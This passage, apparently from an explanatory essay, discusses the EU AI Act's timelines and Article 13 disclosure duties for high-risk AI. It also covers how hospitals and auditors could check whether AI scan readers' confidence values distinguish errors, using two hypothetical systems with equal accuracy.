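Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital that wants to hold a vendor to these articles should therefore check which timetable applies.

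Article 13 requires providers to disclose more than average accuracy. A vendor that knows its scan reader does badly on children's scans would have to say so, which is the kind of limit Jones expects a trustworthy person to disclose. But the vendor may not know about the weakness, and the night physician may never read the instructions that contain the warning. The duties also depend on what the provider intends the system for. A general chatbot does not usually become high-risk because a voter asks it when the polls close, although users most need to know its limits when they ask questions nobody planned for.

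Outside audits could test self-monitoring without any new law. If a hospital kept the confidence value for every output, an auditor could compare those values with what radiologists later found and calculate how well they distinguished errors from correct outputs. The outside test of legal research tools mainly counted false and unsupported answers instead. Counting errors takes less work and is possible even when a product shows no confidence values, but a hospital should know if its product shows none.

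Auditing signalling takes more effort because someone has to watch people use the system. Kawakami and colleagues learned more about what the Allegheny score conveyed by sitting beside screeners than they could have from the model's documentation. For the scan reader, an auditor might spend a few nights in the emergency department and note what the physician does when the screen shows "62%".

If nobody does either, a difference between systems A and B, the two imaginary scan readers that were each right on 900 of 1,000 scans, could go unreported. Both vendors could truthfully declare 90% accuracy, and neither article explicitly requires them to reveal that B's confidence drops on the scans it is likely to get wrong, while A's never changes.
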